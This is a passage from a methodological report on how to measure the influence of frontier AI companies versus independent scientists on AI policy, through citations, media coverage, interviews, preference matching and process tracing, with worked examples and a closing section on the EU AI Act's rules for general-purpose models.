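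The analyst must also record why the document cites each work. Governments often cite a company's publication because they are discussing the company. The analyst can check for this by asking whether the government's sentence would still be true if the company were wrong. "The developer reports that its model passed the test" would still be true, so the government is discussing the company's document. If the government instead writes "The model passed the test" and cites the company, it is relying on the company as an authority.

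Suppose an analyst draws 40 references at random from one government paper on AI risk and codes them as follows. The numbers are invented.

| Authors | Cited as authority | Cited as the thing under discussion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI company | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Joint | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Independent | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| Government | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 27 | 13 | 40 |

Companies and independent researchers each have 14 citations in total. Companies lead by 20 to 14 if joint papers count as company work. But if only sources cited as authorities count, independent researchers lead by 14 to 4, or by 14 to 9 when joint papers are added to the companies' total. The sample is also small. The companies' share of 35 per cent (14 of 40) has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way, so the analyst could not claim a difference between two governments whose company shares were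 35 and 25 per cent.

Officials may cite company research simply because it is prominent in the field, so even if company papers made up a large share of the sources cited in official documents, that would not prove that lobbying worked. Färber and Tampakis found that other researchers cited company papers 83.6 times on average, almost five times as often as purely academic ones, partly because of a few famous papers.

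### A report that scientists wrote for governments

The strongest evidence of scientists' reach in official documents is a report they wrote, rather than one that cites them. Governments at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit commissioned a scientific assessment of general-purpose AI, written by a team led by Yoshua Bengio. The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), appeared in January 2025. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second.

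The 2026 edition names 34 writers, including Bengio. Going by the affiliations it lists, 19 worked at universities or academic research institutes and 12 at think tanks, non-profits and other research organisations. Two had no institution, and one worked for the funding agency ARIA. None worked for a frontier AI company, though some would get an industry flag under the main-post rule. For example, David Duvenaud of the University of Toronto had worked at Anthropic, and Girish Sastry had worked at OpenAI.

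Governments had a limited formal role in writing the report. Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the OECD and the United Nations each nominated a member of an advisory panel. The panel gave only technical feedback, and the writers had full discretion over the content. The British government was more involved than the others. Nine staff of its AI Security Institute served in the secretariat, alongside five from Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal, and the Crown owns the copyright. The United States is not among the 29 countries, so the report is much weaker evidence of scientists' influence on the US government than on the British government.

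Companies could comment on a consolidated draft, at the same stage as civil society groups and the report's senior advisers. The writers considered the comments and used those they thought appropriate, so no company had a veto. Fourteen firms, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, reviewed the first edition. OpenAI was not listed until the second edition, when the number rose to 18. A separate list of informal reviewers gives names without employers. It includes James Manyika, a senior Google executive, and Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind, so counting only the listed firms understates the companies' opportunities to comment. The acknowledgements don't record what any reviewer asked for or what the writers changed.

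The writers also depended on companies for some of their evidence. Their finding that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in cyberattacks relies on "security analyses by AI companies", which outsiders can seldom check. Elsewhere they wrote about companies as a subject rather than using them as a source, stating that 12 published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. The reference list marks industry-affiliated works with an asterisk, which would make it easier to count how often the writers relied on them.

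Governments influenced the report through its mandate. The writers could not recommend policies, unlike the scientists who chaired the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. The 2025 edition covered bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright, but after a consultation the 2026 edition left these out to concentrate on risks from the most capable models. That matched a priority the governments had already set at Bletchley. A scientist whose main concern was discrimination could reasonably conclude that the report had given some scientists more reach and others less.

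Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, called the *International AI Safety Report 2026* "an essential tool for policymakers" in a foreword. The Australian government's page on the report summarises its findings and names the Australian panel member and reviewers. Both are evidence of uptake, but neither connects the report to a particular rule. A consultation paper or impact assessment that cited a finding and changed a proposal because of it would be stronger evidence.

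Anyone who counts later citations should also check whether the citing and cited documents share authors. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) advised Governor Gavin Newsom on AI rules. Rishi Bommasani and Scott Singer also helped write the 2026 international report, and two more of the California report's 23 authors informally reviewed it. If one of these reports cites the other, that is evidence of a well-connected group of scientists, but only weak evidence that the cited report persuaded an independent body of officials.

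### Citing after the decision and borrowing without credit

Officials may look for supporting research only after they have chosen a policy. Furnas and colleagues distinguish substantive use of science, in which evidence shapes a decision, from strategic use, in which it supports a position already held. Citation data alone can't separate the two. The citations in the minimum wage papers look strategic, since each think tank cited research that suited its politics, but the writers may have formed their political views partly by reading that research.

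Dates can rule out some claims of influence. Rishi Sunak announced Britain's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) in autumn 2023, more than a year before the first full *International AI Safety Report* was published. The report therefore could not have influenced that decision, even if later documents cite it in support of the institute. It could still have influenced later choices about the institute's budget or powers, but an analyst would have to date each of those separately.

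Citation counts also miss ideas that officials adopt without naming a source. An adviser may copy a definition from a company's briefing, or a minister may repeat an argument from a private conversation with a professor. The counts probably understate companies' influence more than scientists', because companies had more one-to-one meetings with senior ministers in the available records, while scientists publish much of their advice in citable form.

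Borrowed terms are hard to trace, as the word "frontier" shows. The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 stressed safety risks at the "frontier" of AI. Governments may have taken the term from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which had founded the Frontier Model Forum that July. But in the same month, researchers from universities and think tanks wrote a paper on regulating "frontier AI" with co-authors from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The shared word alone doesn't establish which group officials took it from, or whether they took it from either.

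Distinctive borrowings are easier to trace. If a draft law contains an unusual numerical threshold that had appeared only in one company's submission, the company is a likely source. A copied mistake is stronger evidence, because two authors are unlikely to make the same error independently. Researchers need dated drafts and submissions to find such cases, and governments publish these more often for formal consultations than for private briefings.

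## Shares of media coverage

Journalists choose whom to quote, so executives and scientists can be heard through the press without an invitation from officials. Press coverage may also reach politicians who would never read a consultation response. But researchers count coverage in several ways, and the method can determine which group has the larger share.

### Mentions, quotations, topics and labels

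The simplest method is to count mentions of a name. Software can do this for thousands of articles, but an article about a lawsuit against OpenAI may name Sam Altman ten times without quoting him. Counting direct quotations comes closer to measuring who gets to speak. Communication researchers say a group has "standing" when the press treats it as a speaker with its own arguments and not just as a subject for others to discuss. Researchers can also record each article's main topic, or the labels journalists give their sources, such as "AI expert" or "critic".

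Suppose a newspaper article about the launch of a new model names the company's chief executive six times and quotes one sentence from the launch speech. It also names two professors once each and quotes both, calling one an expert and the other a critic. The executive is ahead of the professors six to two in mentions but behind two to one in people quoted. A researcher counting topics would class the whole article as industry news.

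*Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025) used two methods to analyse articles from eight American, British, German and Swiss newspapers. Human coders identified each argument about AI and recorded who made it, while software counted the people and organisations that appeared as the subject of a sentence. With journalists excluded, the human coders attributed 36 per cent of arguments to business, 31 per cent to scientists and 9 per cent to politicians. In the software count, politicians had 38 per cent, scientists 24 per cent and business 22 per cent.

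The human coding is the better measure of standing, because someone can be the subject of a sentence without saying anything about AI, as in "the minister visited the laboratory". The articles date from November 2020 to November 2022, ending two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### British and American studies from 2018 to 2024

The best-known British figures come from *An Industry-Led Debate*, a 2018 study by the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford. It covered eight months of AI reporting in six UK news outlets. Nearly 60 per cent of the articles centred on industry products, announcements and initiatives. The products included running shoes and sex robots, so many of these articles were not about the companies that now lead AI development.

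The study's other main figure, 33 per cent for industry sources, has been reported in two ways. The Reuters Institute's press release, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, gives it as the share of articles based on industry sources. The institute's later publications give it as industry's share of unique sources, with academics at about 17 per cent. The second version fits the study's summary better, because the summary describes industry as the largest group of sources.

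A 2019 follow-up, the Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts*, searched coverage from 114 news outlets since 1980 for the names of the 150 most cited AI academics in each of the UK and the US. The 16 per cent who had industry affiliations received 65 per cent of the news mentions but 18 per cent of the academic citations. More than half of the 300 academics had no news mentions.

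How an analyst classifies mixed ties therefore matters even more here than it did for the Senate hearings. Counting everyone with an industry affiliation as industry moves almost two-thirds of these academics' mentions to the companies' side. The finding doesn't show that a company post brings publicity, because companies also hire academics who are already famous. Journalists' habits also widen the gap. Some told the researchers that they return to people who speak well and that they reuse quotations from other outlets, so a single interview can produce many mentions.

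Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, studied New York Times articles from January to March 2024. Of the people quoted, 67 per cent worked in the commercial technology industry. The study's web page, *Selective Perspectives*, gives civil society's share as 6 per cent. Academics therefore made up at most 27 per cent, since the remainder also includes government and everyone else.

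Barakat also reports that the newspaper tended to call company insiders "experts", while it called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert" and often presented people from outside the industry as sceptics. These are selected examples without a count, so they are weaker evidence than the percentages. But counting quotations misses the effect of such labels, since a reader may discount a professor introduced as a contrarian.

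Birhane and colleagues cite a larger study, of 1,000 articles, from *Reframing AI in Civil Society*, a 2023 report by Jonathan Tanner and John Bryden of the research group Rootcause. In that study, corporate voices were by far the most quoted, and no civil society voice reached the top 25. Birhane and colleagues do not give the countries, outlets or dates the study covered. A top-25 list is also a poor measure of a group's total share. If journalists quoted 200 campaigners once each, none would make the list, though together they might be quoted more often than the company heads.

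The European AI & Society Fund's *Shaping the AI debate* says research by Rootcause shows that industry representatives "monopolise" coverage. That is a much stronger claim than saying they are quoted most often, and the fund's summary gives no figures. The fund supported the research and also finances campaign groups.

### Counts from 2025 and 2026

The largest recent counts come from CARMA, a media-monitoring firm that sells its analysis to companies. Its article *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* covers 12,000 articles published in 2025 by 500 leading outlets in 37 countries and territories. Among AI leaders, Altman had 33 per cent of the coverage, Elon Musk 27 per cent, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic 4 per cent. Sanchis (2026), in *Perceptions of AI*, repeated the count for 6,006 articles from January to June 2026. Musk had 30 per cent, Altman 28 per cent, Amodei 17 per cent, and Demis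 Hassabis of Google DeepMind 3 per cent.

These rankings can't be used to compare executives with scientists. All ten people in the 2026 ranking run companies, and their shares add up to 100 per cent. Altman's 28 per cent is therefore a share of the attention those ten received, not of all AI coverage. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer who left Google in 2023, and Yoshua Bengio are not in the ranking, regardless of how often newspapers quoted them.

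Sanchis's breakdown of commentators is more useful. Chief executives made up 30 per cent, other senior executives 25, regulators 22 and academics 14, so company leaders outnumbered academics by about four to one. But the executives came from all kinds of companies, including banks and retailers that use AI. The report is also inconsistent. Its summary gives the share of chief executives as "almost half", which is closer to the 43 per cent CARMA gave for 2025.

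| Study | Coverage | What it counted | Industry | Academics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters Institute | Six UK outlets, 2018 study | Unique sources | 33% | 17% |
| Zai and colleagues, human coding | Eight papers, 2020–2022 | Arguments, excluding journalists' own | 36% | 31% |
| Zai and colleagues, software | Same papers | Subjects of sentences, excluding journalists | 22% | 24% |
| Barakat | New York Times, early 2024 | People quoted | 67% | 27% at most |
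| Sanchis | 500 outlets worldwide, early 2026 | Commentators | 55% | 14% |

The rows do not form a trend, because each study defined industry and chose its outlets differently. The ranking is fairly consistent, with industry first in every row except the software count, which is the weakest measure of who was speaking. *Concentrated, Corporate, and Camouflaged*, an Indonesian study based on the British one, found a similar gap in early 2024, with business at 56 per cent of sources and academics at 13 per cent.

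A large share of the quotations does not guarantee favourable coverage or trust. Nielsen, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, cites a review of 30 studies that found mostly positive reporting. But Vicsek, Fehér and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype*, found a generally cautious tone in 208 articles from three leading American newspapers. In Sanchis's survey of 6,300 people in 19 countries, academics were the most trusted voices on AI and chief executives were among the least trusted.

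### Company news and policy views

Much of the coverage of lab executives is about their businesses. *2023 AI Flash Report* (Rollason, 2024) found that mentions of Altman in AI coverage rose by 8,824 per cent in 2023, and attributed the jump to OpenAI's firing and rehiring of him that November. Those stories gave readers a lot of information about OpenAI's board but probably very little about Altman's views on licensing. In early 2026, according to Sanchis, 11 per cent of coverage of chief executives and AI was about layoffs, and more than half of those articles were negative. Using mentions as a measure of the executives' success would count all of this coverage in their favour.

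Other articles report what executives want from government. *AI* (2023), an article from the German international broadcaster DW, set out the rules that Altman, Amodei, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg favoured. An analyst could separate the two kinds of coverage by coding each quotation as company news, a claim about the technology or a view on policy. Suppose newspapers quote an executive 100 times in a year, 8 of them about policy, and a professor 20 times, 15 of them about policy. The executive leads by five to one overall, but the professor has nearly twice as many quotations about policy.

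Amodei's share rose from 4 to 17 per cent, which Sanchis attributes to Anthropic's clashes with the US government over export controls and military uses of AI. This shows that a policy dispute can also bring coverage. The rise is better evidence of a voice on policy than Altman's jump in 2023, but it is poor evidence that coverage changed policy, because the government's own actions helped generate the coverage.

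### How coverage could affect policy

Coverage could set the policy agenda through voters. When newspapers report heavily on a subject, readers tend to see it as more important, and politicians may then feel pressure to act. Coverage could also influence policymakers directly, since ministers and their advisers read the press. *Multifocal analysis of narratives and representations of the European AI Act*, a study of Spanish coverage, found that the reporting seemed aimed more at politicians, experts and interested organisations than at ordinary users of AI.

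Politicians also read different outlets. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that right-leaning American outlets focused most on malicious uses of AI, while left-leaning ones focused on social, economic and environmental risks. A scientist who appears often in left-leaning newspapers may therefore have little effect on a Republican committee chair, and a national average of media coverage would not show this.

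To show that media coverage changed the policy agenda, a researcher would need evidence that coverage rose before officials took up the subject, and that officials took up the particular risk or proposal in the news, not just AI in general. A reference to the coverage in a debate or an internal briefing would help show that officials had seen it. The researcher would also need a comparison, because the release of a new model can prompt journalists and officials to act at the same time. One option is to look at weeks when a war or an election pushed AI out of the news. If parliamentary questions about AI fell in those weeks although the technology was advancing as fast as before, the drop in coverage would be a likely cause. The counts described above measured coverage but did not test its effect on policy.

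### The May 2023 statement on extinction risk

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling on governments and others to treat the risk of human extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed it, and so did Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell.

An analyst can't credit coverage of the joint statement to either group alone. The executives' signatures made it unusual, because company heads were warning about their own technology, and the scientists gave it an authority that the companies lacked. Nobody can observe how much attention it would have received with only one group's signatures. Counting the names in each article would mostly measure which signatories journalists thought their readers would recognise. It is better to put these articles in a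 joint category and leave them out when comparing the groups.

Monthly totals make it even harder to credit coverage to one group. In Rollason's data, May 2023 had more AI coverage than any other month that year. The Cision *2023 AI Media Landscape Report* (2023), from a public relations software company, marks four events that month: Hinton's departure from Google, Altman's Senate testimony, an OpenAI post on governing superintelligence, and the statement. The first involved a scientist, the next two involved OpenAI, and the statement involved both scientists and executives. Daily counts could separate Hinton's departure from Altman's testimony about two weeks later, but they could not divide credit for the statement between the two groups.

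The signatories did not represent all scientists either. Nielsen describes a complaint by the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt that reporting on extinction distracts from present harms such as discrimination.

The coverage was extensive, but its effect is uncertain. The Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete* argues that messages about existential risk have not produced sustained public mobilisation. The coverage may have made the subject more urgent for Rishi Sunak, but he had already discussed existential threats with company heads six days earlier, according to their joint statement.

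## Testing for influence: interviews, preference matching and process tracing

Counts of meetings, hearings, submissions, citations and articles do not measure influence, because they don't show what a government would have done if a company or a scientist had kept quiet. Political scientists have long tried to solve the same problem in research on lobbying. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, sorts their methods into three: asking people which groups had influence (attributed influence), comparing what each group wanted with what it got (preference matching, which Dür calls preference attainment), and following one decision step by step (process tracing).

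Each method has to account for the many ways a group can influence policy. A group can lobby officials, campaign to change public opinion or help choose the people who will decide. It can also be so important to the economy that officials worry about where it will invest. It may act before a proposal exists, while legislators debate it or when regulators apply it. Opposing groups can cancel each other out, so a text may stay the same because both sides lobbied heavily.

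### Asking people who had influence

Interviews and surveys are the simplest method. Researchers can ask a group about its own influence or its rivals', or they can ask outside experts. A well-informed person can take account of private conversations that left no record.

But people may misjudge influence or have reasons to misreport it. A trade association may exaggerate its influence to impress its members, or play it down so that opponents don't organise. Dür reports that in European trade policy, non-governmental organisations complained that they had little influence compared with business, while business lobbyists complained of the reverse. A researcher who interviewed only one side would have missed this disagreement.

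Wei and colleagues used this method to study American AI policy. They conducted 17 interviews, each 40 to 60 minutes long: two with congressional staffers (one current and one former), five with people in academia or research, and ten with people in civil society (six in the United States, three in the EU and one in the UK). They did not contact anyone who then worked for a company developing general-purpose AI. The table shows the number of interviews in which interviewees identified each channel of industry influence as important.

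| Channel | Meaning | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings and events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing academics, who then influence officials | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding information or releasing it selectively | 9 |
| Status | Benefiting from officials' respect for expertise or social standing | 7 |
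| Media capture | Influencing journalists, who then influence officials or the public | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Giving money or favours to politicians | 4 |
| Information overload | Flooding officials with material | 1 |

Fifteen of the 17 experts thought companies shaped the agenda, but this figure does not measure how far the companies succeeded, and there is no comparable figure for scientists. Both limits follow from the interview protocol that Wei and colleagues published. They asked which industry actors took part in AI policy and what those actors wanted, then showed each interviewee a table of ways in which industry can influence policy and asked which were most relevant. None of the set questions was about what scientists had achieved. The researchers also added earlier interviewees' suggestions to the table as they went along, so not everyone chose from the same list.

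Interviewees' perceptions of influence may also reflect publicity. Two interviewees independently mentioned Cédric O, a former French digital minister who joined the AI company Mistral and lobbied for looser EU rules. Bloomberg had reported on the case in 2023, so both may have read the same news. Another interviewee cited the share of the European Commission's registered AI meetings that went to industry, a figure that Wei and colleagues trace to Corporate Europe Observatory. An analyst who treated that interview and the meeting count as separate evidence would be counting the same meetings twice.

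Dür warns that experts may generalise from a few prominent cases, repeat the findings of published studies or fall back on accepted beliefs such as "big companies are powerful". Such errors could exaggerate the influence of Sam Altman, whose Senate testimony made headlines, or just as easily that of Geoffrey Hinton. They could also lead experts to overlook a company lawyer or little-known professor who spoke at length by phone with the official drafting the bill.

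Interviews are more useful when people describe what they saw. The former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies like to argue over technical details, where they know far more than officials do. A researcher can check that claim by looking at which clauses changed after technical briefings. The interview protocol included a question about whether interviewees had personally seen each channel in use, but the published totals don't separate first-hand knowledge from hearsay.

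The answers on academic capture complicate the comparison between companies and scientists. An AI ethics researcher recalled asking a small group of people at a conference, all very critical of corporate influence, how many had ever been affiliated with DeepMind. A large percentage had. If company money affects which questions academics study, tracing a provision to a professor does not rule out earlier influence by a company.

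### Coding news reports

Birhane and colleagues searched news articles for signs of influence. They listed 27 "capture mechanisms" in five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, market power, evasion of the law, and influence over research and public debate. Two researchers read each of 100 articles and marked every mechanism they found, for a total of 249 instances.

The choice of articles had a large effect on the results. Twenty-five were drawn at random from a pool of 100 that experts had collected specifically because they were about capture. The other 75 were Reuters articles from the periods around three international AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the first set and 3 per cent of the Reuters articles. The revolving door, in which people move between government and the companies it regulates, appeared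 in 24 per cent and 5 per cent respectively. All of the first 25 articles contained a capture mechanism, while 11 of the Reuters articles had none.

Even the Reuters set can't be used to compare industry with scientists. To make the shortlist, an article needed at least one of 17 terms in its title. These included "openai", "google", "musk", "nvidia" and "ceo", along with general terms such as "policy" and "summit", but no scientist or university. The coding scheme also had no category for influence by scientists, so the total of 249 to zero results from the design. If a minister adopted a professor's proposal over the objections of every AI company, the coders could record the companies' resistance but not the professor's success.

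Many of the instances are also not attempts to change policy. Apart from efforts to shape public debate, the most common category was evasion of the law, including breaches and disputed readings of competition, privacy, copyright and labour law. Ignoring a copyright law may do serious harm, but it does not change the law. The exact total also depends on the coders' judgement. Before the two coders discussed their disagreements, they had marked identical mechanisms in only 21 articles and had none in common in 35.

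Birhane and colleagues write that their study "does not seek to quantify the extent to which capture occurs" and can't show whether the mechanisms affected regulation. Their conclusion that policymakers should treat the industry's influence as an emergency therefore has to rest on other evidence. The list of mechanisms is still useful to anyone investigating a particular decision, because it includes tactics that are easy to overlook, such as organising small firms to oppose a rule. To compare companies and scientists fairly, researchers would have to start with a sample of policy decisions and look for the same kinds of action by both groups.

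### Comparing requests with results

Preference matching begins with decisions. The researcher establishes what each group wanted on each issue and checks how close the outcome came. Christine Mahoney did this for 26 EU issues, which she found by asking a random sample of lobbyists what they had worked on most recently. Because the method compares only requests and results, it can detect the effects of lobbying that only the participants knew about. It also works for large numbers of decisions. Dür reports that Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 issues in the United States and found that business was only slightly more successful than other groups, and that a group's money was a weak predictor of success. AI policy may differ, but this finding is a good reason not to assume that the side with the bigger budget gets its way.

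The closest match is not always the most influential group. Suppose a company wants AI developers to have 30 days to report a serious accident, and a scientist wants them to have one day. The final rule gives them five. The scientist is 4 days from the outcome and the company is 25 days from it, so the scientist seems to have won. But suppose the ministry would have chosen three days if nobody had lobbied. The text then moved two days in the company's direction. A better measure is how much closer the outcome came to each group's wish:

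Gain = |wish − rule without lobbying| − |wish − final rule|

| | Wish | Distance from the rule without lobbying (3 days) | Distance from the final rule (5 days) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 30 days | 27 | 25 | +2 |
| Scientist | 1 day | 2 | 4 | −2 |

Even a loss of two days doesn't prove that the scientist had no influence, because without the scientist the company might have pushed the deadline to ten days. This problem of damage prevented also applies to a company that dislikes a new law but has talked ministers out of a much stricter one.

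Researchers need a substitute for the rule that would have been adopted without lobbying. Gerald Schneider and Konstantin Baltz, who studied 15 Commission proposals in four countries, used the first position of the ministry in charge. That works only if the ministry had not already adjusted its position to suit the groups it expected to hear from. If a ministry softens its first draft because it fears losing a data centre, this method misses the company's influence on that draft.

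Stated wishes can also be unreliable. A company that would happily accept five days may ask for 30 so that five looks like a concession. If it gets five, comparing the result with its public demand will show a failure, even though the company got everything it wanted. The comparison can also overstate a company's success. Wei and colleagues cite reports that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. If such a company publicly endorses a bill that it has privately tried to kill, the bill's passage will count as a success for it.

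Governments and companies may also want the same thing. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan promised faster permits for data centres and chip factories, partly by reducing environmental regulation. IAPP found that this went further than commenters had suggested. Officials who go beyond what anyone requested in a consultation probably have reasons of their own, although companies may have asked for more in private. A match can also arise by chance, for instance when a ministry copies a foreign law that contains a clause a scientist happens to favour.

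Reactions to the plan show that people can infer influence from a match alone, or claim it without checking for one. Public Knowledge's *President Trump’s AI Action Plan Misses the Mark*, a statement from an American advocacy group, cited the plan's support for AI evaluation and research as a sign that experts' comments had reached the White House. Public Citizen's *People’s AI Action Plan Launches to Provide Counter-Weight*, which contains the launch statement of a coalition of more than 90 organisations, said that Big Tech interests had written the plan. The coalition made this claim days before the administration's announcements, so it can't have based it on a comparison with the published text. Both statements may be partly right, but neither identifies a passage that would have been different without the experts or the companies.

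A simple success rate counts every issue equally. A company that got its way on two of ten issues would score 20 percent, even if those two decided whether the law applied to its models at all and the other eight concerned paperwork. Researchers can weight the issues by importance, but they then need reliable information on what each group cared about most.

### Following one decision through the record

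In process tracing, the researcher collects drafts, emails, meeting records, submissions and interviews about a single decision, puts them in order of date, and uses them to test rival explanations. Unlike preference matching, this can show how influence worked. It is slow, so researchers usually apply it to a few well-known disputes, which may not be typical.

Process tracing can miss influence when records are missing. If a company made its case in an unrecorded phone call, the researcher may find nothing and wrongly conclude that the company had no influence. A researcher relying on public documents may also credit a scientist's paper with a change that a company had requested first.

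Researchers also disagree about how large an effect has to be before it counts as influence. Dür gives the example of an oil industry group that opposed a European compensation fund for oil spills. The fund was never created, but the case study concluded that the group was not particularly influential because it had influenced only technical questions. Dür disagrees, since the group got what it wanted. The same dispute could easily arise over AI, where the amount of computing power above which a law covers a model is a technical question that also determines which companies have to comply.

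*Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) describes four tests for judging how much a piece of evidence proves. The table applies them to an invented claim that a company persuaded officials to exempt small AI models from a testing rule.

| Test | Evidence to look for | If it turns up | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | The company met the minister a month before the exemption appeared | The claim is slightly more likely | The claim is slightly less likely |
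| Hoop | The company asked for the exemption before officials chose it | The claim survives but is not confirmed | The claim is ruled out |
| Smoking gun | An official's email says the exemption went in because the company asked for it | The claim is confirmed | The claim is only somewhat weaker, because officials rarely write such emails |
| Doubly decisive | A complete drafting file gives the company's request as the only reason for the change | The claim is confirmed and its rivals are ruled out | The claim is ruled out, because a complete file would contain the real reason |

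Most published evidence on AI policy is of the straw-in-the-wind kind. An expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues recalled that a top aide to Senator Chuck Schumer had left for a policy job at Microsoft, which then became the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI Insight Forum. The hire may have helped, but Microsoft was also one of the largest AI companies and OpenAI's main backer, so it might have had two seats anyway.

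Hoop tests need only reliable dates, which makes them the most practical way to eliminate claims. For example, dates rule out the *International AI Safety Report* as a cause of Britain's AI Safety Institute. But a company may make a request before it puts one in writing. If officials chose the exemption in March and the company's submission is dated April, the claim still passes the test if the company had raised the matter by phone in February.

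Smoking guns usually come from leaks, lawsuits or freedom of information requests. Doubly decisive evidence is even scarcer, and BetterEvaluation, a guide to evaluation methods, notes that it is rarely available. Collier warns against applying the four categories rigidly, since the same document can be strong or weak evidence depending on what else the researcher knows.

In a 2019 addendum, Collier notes that competing explanations are not always mutually exclusive. A company and a scientist may both have asked for the exemption. If officials needed both the company's assurance that the rule would be workable and the scientist's assurance that it would be safe, both had influence, because the exemption would have failed if either assurance had been missing. If either request would have been enough, removing one would have changed nothing, so by the strict definition neither the company nor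 the scientist had influence alone, though together they did. In both cases, it would be wrong to conclude that the scientist caused the exemption and the company therefore did not.

### A worked example with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is a formula for updating a belief when new evidence arrives. To apply it, a researcher must state how likely the evidence would be if the favoured explanation were wrong, a step people often skip when arguing about lobbying. The numbers in this example are hypothetical.

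A draft AI law contains a new clause on reporting accidents, which a company had lobbied for. Either the lobbying produced the clause, or officials would have included it anyway. Before looking at the wording, a researcher thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the lobbying produced it. The researcher then finds that the clause repeats an unusual phrase from the company's submission. If the lobbying produced the clause, the chance of finding the phrase in the draft is 60 per cent, since officials often rewrite what they are given. If officials would have included the clause anyway, the chance is 15 per cent, because they might still have borrowed a convenient phrase.

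The updated belief is

P(company responsible, given the phrase) = (0.30 × 0.60) ÷ [(0.30 × 0.60) + (0.70 × 0.15)] = 0.18 ÷ 0.285 ≈ 0.63

Out of 1,000 such clauses, the company would be responsible for 300, and its phrase would appear in 180 of those. Officials would have written the other 700 anyway, and the phrase would appear in 105 of them. So of the 285 clauses with the phrase, the company would be responsible for 180, or 63 per cent. Finding the phrase roughly doubles the researcher's confidence, but there is still more than a one in three chance that the company supplied only the words.

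Readers who begin with different beliefs will end with different ones:

| Belief before | After finding the phrase | After looking and not finding it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | 5% |
| 30% | 63% | 17% |
| 50% | 80% | 32% |

How strongly the phrase supports the claim of influence depends on the ratio between the two chances, here 60 to 15, or four to one. Suppose the researcher learns that the phrase comes from a published international standard that officials could easily have read. The chance of finding it without the company's influence might then be 50 per cent instead of 15. The updated belief would fall from 63 to 34 per cent, just above the initial 30 per cent.

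The date of a draft can be stronger evidence than its wording. Suppose the phrase was distinctive after all, but the researcher finds an earlier draft that contains the reporting requirement in different words and predates any known contact with the company. The researcher judges that such a draft would exist in 5 per cent of cases where the company was responsible, since an earlier call might have gone unrecorded, and in 40 per cent of cases where it was not. The researcher's belief that the company was responsible then drops from 63 to 18 per cent. This second step assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent. A newspaper article about the matching phrase would add nothing, because the researcher has already counted the phrase.

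All these percentages are imprecise judgements, but writing them down lets a critic object to a particular number. Someone who thinks officials copy from submissions all the time can replace the 15 per cent with a higher figure and see how much the case weakens.

### Four questions to ask of a provision

Dür expects process tracing to underestimate influence, because records are incomplete, and preference matching to overestimate it, because some matches have other causes. Using the two methods together can reduce both errors. Bas Arts and Piet Verschuren developed a combined approach that also uses interviews. It compares a group's view of its own influence with the views of other key players and with the researcher's analysis. If the results conflict because a clause matches a company's request but no record connects the two, the researcher should first check how much of the record is public.

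The combined approach consists of four questions about a particular provision of an AI law or policy. The answers can support a claim of influence, but a claim of regulatory capture would also have to meet Carpenter and Moss's standard.

1. Who proposed it first? The researcher looks for the earliest dated version of the specific idea, such as a numerical threshold or a reporting deadline, because general calls for "safety" or "innovation" fit almost any outcome. Anyone who took up the idea only after officials had adopted it can't have originated it, though they may have helped to keep it in the text.
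2. Who opposed it? A provision that passed against the wishes of every large AI company is hard to explain as their work, unless they had fended off something worse. If companies and scientists both supported it, the match can't separate them. Private opposition counts as well as public statements, where evidence of it exists.
3. When did the text change? Comparing successive drafts narrows the search to the days or weeks in which officials added, weakened or removed the words. The researcher can then check who had contact with them in that period and whether the change followed a specific request.
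4. What else could explain it? Officials may have copied an existing law, kept an election promise, reacted to a scandal or a new AI model, or traded the clause for something unrelated. The researcher should ask how likely the same drafts, dates and wording would be under each of these explanations. If they would be just as likely without the company or the scientist, they are no evidence that either one made the difference.

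## European Union: the rules for general-purpose AI models

The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models are well suited to process tracing. Dated versions of the text are public, and journalists and campaigners have obtained many of the requests that companies made in private. After the AI Act passed, companies and scientists also worked on a code of practice that details the Act's duties, so an analyst can follow both groups beyond the vote.

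### From no duties to two tiers

The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 regulated AI by use. It banned a few uses, set strict requirements for "high-risk" ones such as screening job applicants, and left most alone. A model with hundreds of possible uses did not fit this scheme. The table shows how the rules for general-purpose models developed after the proposal. Its main sources are Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) and *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024).

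| Date | Text | Treatment of general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposal | No specific duties |
| December 2022 | Council position | Some high-risk requirements to apply later, once the Commission had settled the details |
| March 2023 | Plan by Parliament's two lead negotiators | High-risk if they produce complex text without human oversight |
| June 2023 | Parliament position | Not high-risk by default, but developers of all "foundation models" must deal with foreseeable risks |
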